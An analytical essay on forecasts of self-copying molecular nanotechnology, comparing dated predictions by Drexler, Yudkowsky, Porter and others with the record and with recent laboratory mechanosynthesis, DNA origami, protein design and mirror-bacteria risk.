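Jones's article gives a good example of why nanotechnology needs self-copying machines. A human cell contains about 10¹⁴ atoms and a pancreas has at least 80 billion cells, so a pancreas contains at least 8 × 10²⁴ atoms. A single device adding a million atoms a second, the speed Drexler projected, would need about 250 billion years to build a pancreas.

*Nanosystems* also projects production systems that can double themselves in under 10,000 seconds. Fifty doublings would turn one device into about 10¹⁵ in less than six days, and together these could place the atoms of a pancreas in about two hours. On this view, the world could go decades without seeing anything useful and then have almost everything within a week, so slow progress in the laboratory would not be reassuring.

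However, this exponential growth starts only once the first factory works, and the deadline depends mostly on how long it takes to develop that factory. Suppose a forecaster allows fifteen years to develop the factory and five to expand production. Exponential growth might cut the five years to almost nothing, but development would still take fifteen.

The better reply is that partial self-copying could help earlier. A machine that makes some of its own parts makes the next machine cheaper, and that one can be more precise. Drexler's plan relies on this kind of improvement, though he called it a "multistage systems engineering effort", which suggests a series of steps rather than a single sudden jump. Bacteria are already cheap self-copying factories that can produce designed proteins in large quantities, and they have not led quickly to machines that build diamond.

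The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a sudden increase in dangerous capabilities was extremely unlikely to surprise someone watching the field closely, unless a government developed the technology in secret, and they disagreed about how plausible that was. The growth argument is a good reason to expect danger soon after the first factory, but almost no reason to expect that factory early.

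### Rivalry and money

Drexler told Smalley that molecular manufacturing would be so powerful that failing to develop it "would be equivalent to unilateral disarmament". If governments believed this, they would have to fund it, and each would have to hurry in case the others were ahead. Companies would have similar reasons to invest and hurry, since a company with a nanofactory could undercut almost every other manufacturer.

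In the early 2000s this looked plausible. The New Atlantis (2004) reported that when lawmakers in Washington discussed the industrial promise of nanotechnology, they had Drexler's molecular manufacturing in mind and thought they were funding it. But the money went to other kinds of nanotechnology, and molecular manufacturing still had no focused programme in 2015.

The organisations that did want to build this nanotechnology were tiny. Open Philanthropy lists 2013 revenue of $814,135 for the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, and $2,194 for the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. The patent application *Positional Diamondoid Mechanosynthesis*, which builds on a 2007 filing, has "Not applicable" under federally sponsored research. In *Nanofactory Roadmap*, Freitas and Merkle still list their full development programme as a research proposal, dated 2008/2025.

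The two sides explain the lack of money differently. Drexler blamed a "dangerous illusion" that the technology was infeasible. Freitas and Merkle wrote that diamond-like machinery had received "zero years" of intense research. Jones thought this unfair, since both men had worked on it as paid researchers and more than 1,300 papers had cited Eigler's work on moving atoms. In the comments under *Six challenges*, he denied any conspiracy and wrote that few scientists applied for grants because few thought the idea had "the remotest chance of working". He said he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop it, but would offer $2 million for preliminary studies and look again in two years.

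Both explanations weaken the case for a short deadline. If Jones is right, the science is hard and money alone would not have produced a factory by 2029. Drexler's explanation allows for fast progress, but only after governments change their minds. He and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that dangerous forms of the technology might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Their forecast is for how long a funded programme would take, so turning it into a date also requires predicting when funding will start. Rivalry between governments does not determine that, because they do not race for something they think is impossible. A convincing experiment could change their minds quickly, so a race remains possible, but none had begun by 2009.

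### Porter's difficulty in imagining a delay

Porter wrote that he found it "hard to see" how twenty years could pass without planet-killing nanotechnology. This is not good evidence that the technology will arrive by then, because people usually can't foresee the delays in a project. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called people's tendency to underestimate how long their plans will take, even when they know that similar plans ran late, the "planning fallacy". People picture the steps that lead to success and overlook most of the things that could go wrong. Drexler quoted a similar remark of Smalley's, that a scientist who says something is possible is "probably underestimating how long it will take". Drexler was more interested in the second half of the remark, which is that a scientist who says something is impossible is probably wrong.

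The usual way to check a short deadline is to ask how long similar projects took. For nanotechnology, these would be technologies that had been described in detail and broke no known law of physics, but had no working prototype. Drexler's comparisons, spaceflight and the atomic bomb, both succeeded. Fusion power also belongs on the list, and researchers have worked on it since the 1950s without producing a commercial power station. Nobody has a complete list, partly because people forget failed proposals, so the true success rate is probably lower than it seems.

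A cruder base rate needs only the waiting time so far. Laplace's rule of succession treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and assumes nothing about that chance beforehand. After *n* years without success, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

*Engines of Creation* came out in 1986, 23 years before Porter's 2009 post, so the rule gives a probability of 20/44, or about 45 per cent, for the following twenty years. Counting from 1959, when the physicist Richard Feynman gave the talk that Drexler credits with the original vision, gives 20/71, or 28 per cent. The rule ignores everything people learned in the meantime, and its answer depends heavily on the starting date. But anyone who wants to go from these numbers to near-certainty needs strong evidence of rapid progress.

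The number of steps matters as well. Suppose that a free-living replicator requires five stages: a working tool tip, reliable bond-making, stable machine parts, a factory that copies itself, and a version that can live outdoors. Suppose also that each stage has an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time. Every stage looks likely to go well, and someone thinking through them one at a time may find it hard to see a delay. If the stages are independent, the chance that all five finish on time is

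0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or 33 per cent.

Real stages are not independent, because some causes affect all of them. In the extreme case, where the five always succeed or fail together, the chance of finishing everything on time is 80 per cent. In a more realistic example, there is a 75 per cent chance of generous funding, and each stage has a 95 per cent chance of finishing on time with the funding and a 35 per cent chance without it. Each stage still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance for all five rises to 58 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the case with funding, since the chance without it is about half of one per cent. Dependence can also lower the chance for all five, for instance if the stages compete for the same few experts and speeding one up delays another.

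A sceptic can misuse this calculation by dividing any project into enough stages to make it look hopeless. Time saved on one stage can also make up for a delay in another, and there may be more than one route. If two independent routes each had a 33 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 55 per cent. But Porter called his twenty years a maximum, and to have even a 95 per cent chance of finishing five independent stages on time, each stage would need a chance of about 99 per cent. By Porter's account, even the first stage existed only in simulation.

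## Dated forecasts since 1986 and how they turned out

When Porter wrote in 2009, people had been predicting dates for molecular nanotechnology for more than fifteen years, and a few of those dates had already passed. Most of the others have passed since then, and nobody has built the predicted machines.

### Drexler's dates

Early supporters of nanotechnology were reluctant to name a year. In 2018, James Lewis of the Foresight Institute thought the clearest statement about timing in the decade after *Engines of Creation* (1986) was one that Drexler made in October 1994. It survives only in a report by Vetter, who relied heavily on another person's notes and apologised for any misrepresentations.

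According to Vetter, Drexler gave two estimates and called both "conservative": people who wanted to rely on nanotechnology should plan on twenty years, and people who worried that a competitor would get it first should plan on ten. Each number was a cautious assumption for a different concern, not one end of a range, although Porter remembered them as a prediction that the technology was ten to twenty years away. Still, since Drexler called twenty years conservative, he presumably expected the technology sooner, and it had not arrived by the end of 2014.

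Drexler also answered people who thought the technology would take a century. He asked what researchers would be doing between 2035 and 2045 that was so difficult that decades of work would still remain. Like Porter, he based his argument on how hard it was to imagine a delay, but he allowed much more time, and the years he named are still in the future.

Sceptics brought up similar promises about artificial intelligence and fusion power. Drexler replied that those fields still had fundamental scientific questions to answer, such as what intelligence is, whereas nanotechnology needed only engineering. This distinction turned out to be a poor guide to how fast the fields would progress. AI has since advanced enormously without anyone settling what intelligence is, and nobody has built a nanofactory. Drexler also asked who in the audience had children under five, and said that those children,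 who are now in their thirties, would probably go through puberty and the singularity at the same time.

Drexler gave *Wired* an earlier prediction in 1993, which is preserved in a database at Elon University. He wrote that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", when devices would shrink to molecular size and a million supercomputers of the day could fit in a pocket. The prediction concerned computers, not factories or replicators, and the phones of 2015 fell far short of it.

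### Yudkowsky's dates

Yudkowsky made many forecasts when he was about twenty. In *Major Technologies*, a mailing list post from January, Yudkowsky (1999) called nanotechnology a "wild card" that could arrive at any time or not at all. He expected everything to be over "one way or the other" by 2025, with 2005 as the earliest date and 2040 as the latest. By "over" he meant either superhuman intelligence or destruction. His central date has passed without either, but 2040 is still ahead.

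By March he was more specific. His most realistic estimate for nanowar was before 2015, and his earliest was 2003. Den Otter (1999) quoted these dates in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* before disagreeing with him about what to do. In July, in another exchange with den Otter, Yudkowsky wrote that nanotechnology would become possible at "2015 CRNS". CRNS stands for "Current Rate No Singularity" and means the year a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and no other major technology on his list came first.

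In an essay from the same period, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology sooner. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critique of his forecasting record, quotes him as believing that Drexler's ballpark figure was now 2013, and as guessing "no later than 2010" himself. He knew of a graph of the smallest size at which people could manipulate materials, and as he remembered it, the line reached single atoms around 2035. He set it aside because it predated the scanning tunnelling microscope and IBM's xenon letters. He also wrote that 100K of information from the future could specify a protein that would lead to nanotechnology overnight. Even if that is true, most of the work would be in finding that information.

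Yudkowsky's most detailed forecast is in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), a strategy document that he was still working on in 2000. It gave nanotechnology a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 65 per cent chance between 2007 and 2015, with 2012 as the 50 per cent point. He then wrote that the 50 per cent point might be 2010 or earlier, because of reported breakthroughs and "announced massive investments". He planned to build a superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived, and elsewhere in the document he suggested that this deadline might be "more on the order of 2005".

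Yudkowsky hedged his forecast, saying it was "equally possible" that AI and nanotechnology would develop at a more relaxed rate. He wrote that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020. He also described his own project's target of 2005 to 2010 as a deadline to beat, not the most likely date.

Yudkowsky's probabilities made slow progress seem much less likely than his words did. He gave a 95 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, which left at most 5 per cent for it arriving after 2020 or never. One simple way to compare two forecasters is to take the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. By that measure, someone who had given even odds of no nanotechnology by 2020 would have done at least ten times better than Yudkowsky.

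He never said how to measure the rate of progress, so he could excuse almost any missed date by saying that his forecast assumed the rate of 2000 and that progress then slowed. The investments were also weaker evidence than they seemed. He may have meant the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton announced in January 2000, but its money went to other kinds of nanotechnology.

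### The 70 per cent quotation

The entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, describes Yudkowsky as giving a "greater than 70% chance" that molecular nanotechnology would arrive between 2003 and 2015, and adding that by default it would kill everyone. The entry cites *On Deference*, but the nanotechnology passage there quotes different words and contains no such percentage.

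The 70 per cent figure probably comes from Yudkowsky's message of March 1999, in which he gave dates for nanowar and wrote that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* restates this as a 70%+ chance of extinction, and somebody seems to have attached that figure to the years 2003 and 2015. However, Yudkowsky was estimating humanity's overall chance of survival, against any threat and over any length of time. His closest forecast of when nanotechnology would arrive is the 65 per cent he gave for 2007 to 2015.

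### From 2005 onwards

In April 2005, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wrote on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that it felt "safe in stating" that general-purpose molecular manufacturing was likely within ten years. It was responding to Doug Lenat, the developer of the AI system Cyc, who expected a singularity in less than ten years. The Center said it had expertise in nanotechnology but not in AI, so it could not judge Lenat's claim. Neither event had happened by the end of 2015.

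In 2005, according to Lewis, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil thought advanced nanotechnology would most likely debut in 2025, with medical nanorobots among its first uses, and expected manufacturing based on it to be widespread by the late 2020s. In 2018 Lewis wrote that this might conceivably come true. 2025 has now passed without that debut, and about three years remain for the technology to be developed and widely used in manufacturing. In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil puts medical nanorobots in the 2030s.

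In 2013, the British science historian James Burke imagined that kits for making a "nano-fabricator" would start to spread around the world in 2040, and that everyone would have one by 2042 because each machine could copy itself.

The main forecasts from before 2015 are:

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Date | Stated probability | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, via Elon University | 1993 | Computing devices of molecular size | About 2015 | None | Missed |
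| Drexler, via Vetter | 1994 | Molecular nanotechnology | 2004 if worried about competitors, 2014 to rely on it | None | Neither date met |
| Yudkowsky | January 1999 | Superhuman intelligence or destruction | 2025 (range 2005–2040) | None | 2025 missed, outer limit open |
| Yudkowsky, via den Otter | March 1999 | Nanowar | Before 2015, earliest 2003 | None for the dates | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, via den Otter | July 1999 | Nanotechnology becomes possible | 2015 at the current rate | None | Missed |
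| Yudkowsky, via *On Deference* | By 1999 | Nanotechnology | No later than 2010 | None | Missed |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | Nanotechnology | 2002–2020; 2007–2015; by 2012, later 2010 or earlier | 95%; 65%; 50% | Missed |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | Deadline for building AI first | Possibly about 2005 | None | Passed without nanotechnology |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, via IEET | 2005 | General-purpose molecular manufacturing | By 2015 | "Likely" | Missed |
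| Kurzweil, via Foresight Institute | 2005 | Advanced nanotechnology; widespread manufacturing with it | 2025; late 2020s | "Most likely" year for the first | First missed, second open |
| Porter | 2009 | Ability to make planet-killing nanotechnology | By October 2029 | None ("maximum") | Open |
| Burke, via Foresight Institute | 2013 | Nano-fabricators spread; everyone has one | 2040; 2042 | None | Open |

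In ten of the twelve rows, the main date has passed without the event. Six of those ten forecasts are Yudkowsky's, and he made them over a year or two. The table covers six people and organisations in total. Four of them have missed their main dates, and the main dates given by Porter and Burke have not yet arrived.

Porter's forecast has three years left to come true. By Laplace's rule, counting from the publication of *Engines of Creation*, it had about a 45 per cent chance in 2009 and now has a chance of 3/(40 + 3 + 1), or about 7 per cent.

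### Reviewers who would not give a date

While the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology was comfortable with a ten-year forecast, the US National Research Council, the research arm of the national academies, was reviewing the same technology for Congress. Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), gave no date for molecular manufacturing. The reviewers doubted that anyone could predict how well such systems would perform or which research path would be best. They recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and link them to the theoretical models.

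A forecaster can't say when a factory will exist without some idea of which route will lead to it and how well each stage has to work. The reviewers said both were unknown, which I find a better reason for withholding a date than general scepticism. They did not claim that the factory was impossible.

In 2007, the Foresight Institute, the research organisation Battelle and the Waitt Family Foundation published a roadmap for "productive nanosystems", covering the path from the nanotechnology of the time to APM. It listed steps but gave no timetable. When Lewis discussed in 2018 how long APM might take, he mentioned the roadmap but took no arrival date from it, and suggested that it was perhaps time for another look at "paths, progress, and possible timelines".

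### Always twenty years away?

Lewis also asked whether APM "always appears to be about 20 years in the future". The table gives some support for this idea. In eight of its twelve rows, the main date is ten to twenty years after the forecast, even though the forecasts were made over a span of two decades.

But individual forecasters did not simply push their dates back each year. Drexler's date barely changed. He named 2015 in 1993 and implied 2014 in 1994, Yudkowsky cites a 1995 *Wired* article in which Drexler predicted 2015, and by 1999 Yudkowsky believed Drexler's figure was 2013. The interval between Drexler's forecasts and the predicted date therefore shrank from 22 years to about 14. Yudkowsky's own 50 per cent point even moved closer. Across forecasters, the interval stayed long mainly because new people, such as Kurzweil and Porter, made new twenty-year forecasts as the old dates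 approached.

A forecast that stays twenty years away is not always a mistake, either. Suppose the technology depends on a lucky discovery that is equally likely every year. If there is an even chance of making it within twenty years, the chance each year is about 3.4 per cent. After ten years without success, the chance for the next twenty is still 50 per cent, so an honest forecaster would repeat the original estimate. The chance of having found nothing between 1993 and 2026 would be

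0.5^(33/20) ≈ 0.32,

so the long wait would not be surprising.

Drexler and Porter could not use this defence. They thought of nanotechnology as an engineering project with known steps, so each finished step should bring completion closer. A constant yearly chance also sets no upper limit on the wait.

### Which forecasts people remember

A list like this one makes forecasters look worse than they were, because people remember dramatic failures. *On Deference* calls its examples "cherry-picked" and says that a more comprehensive review would surely make Yudkowsky look better. It also concedes that using something he wrote at about twenty might be unfair, and that he has since disavowed his pre-2003 work. *Boys Who Cried AI* is even more selective, since it collects predictions because they failed.

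More cautious forecasters rarely appear on such lists, because people have little reason to write about a prediction that hasn't failed. In the comments under *Coming soon (or not)*, a 2008 Soft Machines post, a reader summarised Jones as holding that nanorobots were impossible by 2030 and unlikely before 2050. Jones replied without disputing those dates, and nothing has happened since to contradict them.

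Audiences may also encourage short dates. In his remarks about the singularity, Drexler was replying to people who often asked whether nanotechnology would come in their lifetimes. Jones was suspicious that promoters kept promising "transcendent technologies" within their listeners' lifetimes, especially when the listeners might donate money. He was mainly criticising promises to halt ageing, but in any field, a speaker who predicts that a technology is perhaps 150 years away will probably draw a smaller crowd than one who predicts it sooner.

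Counting the missed forecasts can also mislead. Because nanotechnology has not arrived, every forecast that it would arrive by some past date must have failed. The forecasts are also far from independent. Yudkowsky wrote that he had interpolated between experts' guesses and adjusted for later news, and his example of an expert was Drexler. Porter later cited Drexler's 1994 remark too. Ten missed dates are therefore much weaker evidence than ten separate mistakes would be, and may mostly reflect one mistake that forecasters took from one another.

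### What the missed dates are evidence of

Forecasters set their dates too early because they treated laboratory firsts as steady progress towards a factory, assumed announced funding was for the right project, and relied on the guesses of a few enthusiasts. Anyone who uses these methods again should expect the same result. Porter defended his twenty-year forecast in much the same way, so the record is a good reason to distrust it.

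It is weaker evidence about whether the technology can work. Let *p* be the probability someone gave to feasibility at the start, and let *a* be the chance that a feasible technology would have arrived by now. After seeing that it has not arrived, the probability of feasibility becomes

*p*(1 − *a*) / (*p*(1 − *a*) + 1 − *p*).

If *p* is 50 per cent and *a* is 95 per cent, the result is about 5 per cent. But if a feasible technology had only a 20 per cent chance of arriving by now, the result is about 44 per cent, only slightly down from 50. The missed dates are strong evidence against feasibility only for someone who trusted the schedule, and they are a reason to stop trusting it. The National Research Council's reviewers had found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, while the schedules came mostly from guesswork, so the schedules should be doubted first.

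The lack of funding is a better defence of the technology's feasibility than of the forecasters' judgment, because anyone who predicts a year is also predicting that the work will be funded in time.

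## What laboratories can build today

The field has since received some of the funding it lacked. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, is trying to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing with support from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its main papers. The company's researchers can make and break chosen chemical bonds by mechanical force, and they report their success rates. Their largest carbon pattern has 18 atoms, compared with 70 million in Freitas's design for a minimal replicator.

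### Silicon first

The early mechanical work on single atoms used silicon. In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope, which senses a surface through force rather than electric current, against cold silicon. They pulled out one chosen atom and put an atom back into a gap, without applying a voltage. In 2008, Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues swapped silicon and tin atoms between the tip and the surface at room temperature, spelling "Si" with about a dozen atoms in roughly an hour and a half. Each new atom replaced an old one, so the swaps changed the surface's composition without building anything on top of it.

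Another technique, hydrogen depassivation lithography, uses electrons instead of force. Researchers coat silicon with hydrogen, remove selected hydrogen atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope, and let a gas react with the bare spots. They have made single-atom transistors this way. But the gas molecules arrive in random orientations, and *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have placed only a few elements with true atomic precision, including phosphorus and arsenic. Those are enough for some electronics, but not for a machine with bearings and motors.

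In 2008 the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham won a five-year public grant of more than £1.5 million to test mechanosynthesis, including Freitas and Merkle's proposals for building diamond. The project did not build diamond, and much of what the group published was about silicon. One of its 2012 papers, subtitled "Probing the probe", dealt with how the state of the microscope's tip affects images of silicon at 5 kelvin. Freitas and Merkle computed their tools on the assumption that the position of every atom at the end of the tip is known. In a real microscope it usually isn't, and the tip can change whenever it touches something.

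### A field that looked dead

In 2023 the pseudonymous writer titotal reviewed the diamond programme in the essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. A small group had done most of the research, almost all of it on computers, and the flow of papers had dwindled. Nobody had built even a simple diamond structure by mechanosynthesis. titotal argued that the technology might be impossible, impractical or disappointing, and that it would take a long time in any case.

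One reader replied that the same reasoning would have failed in 1600, when nobody could see how to build a flying machine either. titotal answered that a forecast of "at least 100 years" for flying machines would have been correct in 1600. The reader then argued that a hundred years of progress in 1600 would correspond to about three today, because the world economy took about 600 years to double then and takes about 20 now.

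The size of the economy is a rough guide to technical progress, and the conversion can also be used to argue against the optimists. If progress is now thirty times faster than in 1600, the forty years since *Engines of Creation* amount to 1,200 years at the earlier pace, and no one has built a nanofactory. Both sides in the exchange agreed that the problem was extremely hard and that people would not solve it soon. They disagreed mostly about what a superintelligence could do, which is discussed in *Forecasts in which AI brings nanotechnology*.

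The essay described the published record correctly, but that record was incomplete. Freitas, Merkle and several later CBN authors obtained a patent on mechanosynthesis in the same year. CBN's first paper on its new microscope appeared in December 2025 and has sixty authors, but the company still keeps most of its data private as intellectual property. Open Philanthropy's interviewees had allowed for secret work by governments. CBN has built nothing dangerous, but its work shows that a company can also do years of relevant research while publishing little.

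### Turning the microscope around

CBN addresses the problem of the unknown tip with inverted-mode scanning tunnelling microscopy. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a flat sample. In Ottawa, the moving probe instead ends in a flat silicon crystal, which the researchers clean by heating it to 1,200 °C. Molecules scattered over the opposite surface serve as the sharp tips. Each is a rigid cage on three legs, with a reactive group at the top. The cage is based on adamantane, a small molecule whose atoms are arranged like a fragment of diamond. Chemists make these molecules in ordinary glassware, so their structure is known in advance.

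As the probe passes over a molecule, the current between them produces an image of the probe's flat end. The same molecule then serves as the tool. To place carbon, the researchers go through these steps:

1. They use a voltage to remove the iodine atom that caps the molecule, which exposes a reactive pair of carbon atoms.
2. They line the molecule up with two silicon atoms on the probe that they have already stripped of hydrogen.
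3. They set the voltage to zero and push the two sides together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each attempt and taking an image after each one.
4. When a bond forms between carbon and silicon, they pull the sides apart. If the bond between the carbon and the tool breaks first, the carbon stays on the silicon.
5. They move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

The used molecule has lost its carbon, so the next transfer needs a new molecule. CBN has not shown how to reload used molecules, which a factory would have to do continuously.

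The result depends on which bond breaks in step 4. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes an original tool that held its carbon with a germanium atom, and the calculated strengths of the two competing bonds differed by less than one per cent. On bare silicon, the carbon was about as likely to stay on the surface as to remain on the tool and pull out a silicon atom. The team then shortened the tool's legs and replaced the germanium with carbon, which made the bond to the tool about five per cent stronger. The new tool always pulled out silicon.

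In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) kept the germanium tool but improved the surface by coating it with hydrogen, which left only the two chosen silicon atoms free to react. They placed nine carbon pairs, the 18 atoms mentioned above, in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms.

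The published success rates for the three papers are:

| Operation | Temperature | Successes / attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom from coated silicon | 4.4 K | 27 / 28 | 96% |
| Transfer a carbon pair to bare silicon, in any arrangement | 4 K | 107 / 197 | 54% |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 / 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside the first | 4 K | 71 / 73 | 97% |
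| Extend one of the two pairs to four atoms | 4 K | 45 / 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair as well | 4 K | 27 / 32 | 84% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 / 63 | 100% |
| The same, at a higher temperature | 77 K | 100 / 100 | 100% |

Preparing the surface raised the success rate for the same tool from 54 to 93 per cent, even though the second figure counts only the intended arrangement. This is rapid improvement, but the rate fell to 84 per cent for the last transfer, where the tool had to work next to an existing chain. A useful machine part would be far more crowded. Multiplying the four carbon rates on prepared silicon gives about a 70 per cent chance that an eight-atom pattern comes out right on the first try.

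The perfect score for removing silicon means only that the tool never left carbon behind by mistake. The tool sometimes disturbed a second silicon atom, leaving it loose on the surface, and the team had to go back and remove it. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a cryonics newsletter that is sympathetic to the programme, calls this a rudimentary form of error correction. That seems fair, and it matters because a factory that can find and repair its mistakes does not need to be perfect the first time.

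Jones had warned that surfaces rearrange themselves in ways designers don't expect, and the silicon did. Even at 4 kelvin, the atoms around a single gap kept switching between positions. When Blue and colleagues removed two atoms from neighbouring rows, a new bond formed spontaneously across the trough between them. These results don't rule out the diamond designs, because diamond is stiffer than silicon and the team could explain the structures afterwards with simulations. But they do support Jones's view that designers would have to check each part separately.

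None of the products is diamond, in which every carbon atom bonds to four neighbours in a three-dimensional lattice. CBN's longest carbon structure is a chain of four atoms lying on silicon. All the results come from one company, and peer review is unfinished. A conference abstract by Thanabalasingam, Barrera and colleagues (2026) listed the hydrogen paper as still under review in June, and Future Timeline (2026), a website that follows new technology, noted that the carbon paper had not yet been peer-reviewed either. Damian Allis, a co-author of the carbon paper, said on social media that he had worked on the theory for more than 22 years before he could report such experiments.

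Porter's claim has three years left to come true. When he wrote, the first of the five stages suggested earlier, a working tool tip, existed only in simulation. Such tips now exist for a few reactions on silicon. The second stage, reliable bond-making, has begun. The other three, from stable machine parts to a replicator that operates outdoors, have not begun.

### A billion atoms at eight an hour

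None of CBN's three papers gives a building speed. The procedure is evidently slow, since the researchers take an image after every push and change molecules after every transfer. Sugimoto's letters are a better basis for a calculation. A dozen atoms in an hour and a half is eight atoms an hour, so a device of a billion atoms would take

10⁹ atoms ÷ 8 atoms per hour = 1.25 × 10⁸ hours,

or about 14,000 years. A billion atoms is not a large device. In diamond, they would make a cube about 180 nanometres wide, which is smaller than most bacteria. Freitas's replicator would still take 1,000 years.

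Drexler projected a rate of a million operations a second, which is about 450 million times Sugimoto's rate. At one atom per operation, placing the billion atoms would take less than 17 minutes.

Automation should close part of this gap. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that can manipulate individual molecules to build materials. Such software can run overnight, but the probe still needs time to move, manipulate the molecules and image them. More probes would also help, but to place a billion atoms in one year, a laboratory would need about 14,000 of them working continuously at Sugimoto's rate, each in the right place on the same tiny object or on parts that could be joined later.

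Reliability may be harder to establish than speed. CBN's redesigned tool made 163 removals without an unwanted carbon transfer, but a tool that failed nearly 2 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of doing the same. A 2 per cent failure rate would mean 20 million mistakes in a billion operations. To show with the same confidence that a tool fails less than once in a million times, a laboratory would need about three million successes in a row. That would take 43 years at eight an hour, so laboratories need faster machines even to find out whether the chemistry is reliable enough for a factory.

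The 14,000-year figure assumes a single probe, and nobody would build the device that way, so it is not a forecast. Chip making would also be impractical if one worker had to draw every transistor by hand, but chip makers can print many features at once. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable method yet. A factory that copies itself would help only after somebody had built the first one.

### Letting molecules assemble themselves

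Chemists and biologists avoid the speed problem by working on trillions of molecules at once. In DNA origami, a strand about 7,000 letters long folds into a planned shape when short matching strands bind to it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) reports that a small synthesis produces about 10¹² copies. Each copy contains roughly 450,000 atoms, so one batch puts about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ atoms into designed structures. People have made boxes, gears and rotors this way.

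Shvydun and colleagues describe the results as atomically precise, which overstates their precision. A typical flat origami has around 200 attachment points spread over 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres, so the points are nearly 7 nanometres apart, more than forty times the length of a carbon-carbon bond. The designer chooses the sequence and the overall shape, and ordinary chemistry determines where the atoms go. The structures also tend to fall apart in the body, so researchers coat them with silica, metals or lipids to make them last. The review criticises writers on nanotechnology for preferring doomsday scenarios to these intermediate technologies, although it calls scaling up from the very small a huge barrier for the field.

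Synthetic molecular machines come closer to Drexler's idea of a machine that builds. In 2013, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a track, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them. To get a few milligrams of product, the chemists ran about 10¹⁸ of these machines in parallel. The machine works like a crude ribosome, but the chemists fix the amino acid sequence when they build the track, and each machine works only once. It cannot copy itself or make anything nearly as complicated as itself.

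Protein design has advanced fastest. In 2022, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published protein rotors that fit around protein axles. Heat can shift the parts between positions, but no motor drives them in one direction. AI programs such as RFdiffusion have since made it much easier to design a protein for a given shape or target. In 2025, the same laboratory reported new enzymes that carry out a reaction in several steps.

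This is the soft route that Drexler preferred, and it has advanced a lot since Porter wrote. Laboratories still usually make their designed proteins in living cells, or with machinery taken from cells, so the replicator in the system is an existing bacterium. Nobody has yet taken the later steps from soft machines to a dry factory, and better protein design does not by itself show that those steps will work.

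### Mirror life

The most worrying artificial replicator that anyone has a timeline for is a biological one, the mirror bacterium. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the forms that ordinary life does not use. In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a paper in *Science* by the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists, warned that such an organism could be extraordinarily dangerous.

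The group gave a reason why mirror bacteria would do better than the organisms already here, which most accounts of grey goo did not do for their replicators. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to reversed ones. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them. The group feared that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that nobody could remove them once they were established outdoors.

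Mirror bacteria might starve in the wild because most of the food around them would have the wrong handedness, but Adamala and colleagues argue that they might be able to grow on nutrients that have no handedness. Nobody knows how fast a population would grow this way, so the danger remains uncertain. Mirror bacteria could cause harm by infection without converting the biosphere, though, so the limits on waste heat that Freitas calculated would give little protection.

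The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Their earliest date was therefore late 2034, ten years after their paper and five years after Porter's deadline, and they gave no latest date. Their minimum is easier to defend than Porter's maximum because they could point to specific unsolved problems.

The forecast also came from people with relevant laboratory experience, some of whom had wanted to make mirror cells themselves. Adamala had worked towards one before giving up the goal. People who issue a warning have some reason to make the danger sound close, but to their credit, they put it at least a decade away. That minimum could still be wrong, for example if better tools arrive sooner than they expected.

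Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. In June 2025, scientists and policy specialists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris to discuss what to do. Much of the disagreement is over which research to restrict. Mirror-image molecules that cannot reproduce may make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, and a ban that covered too much of the work leading up to mirror bacteria would stop useful research.

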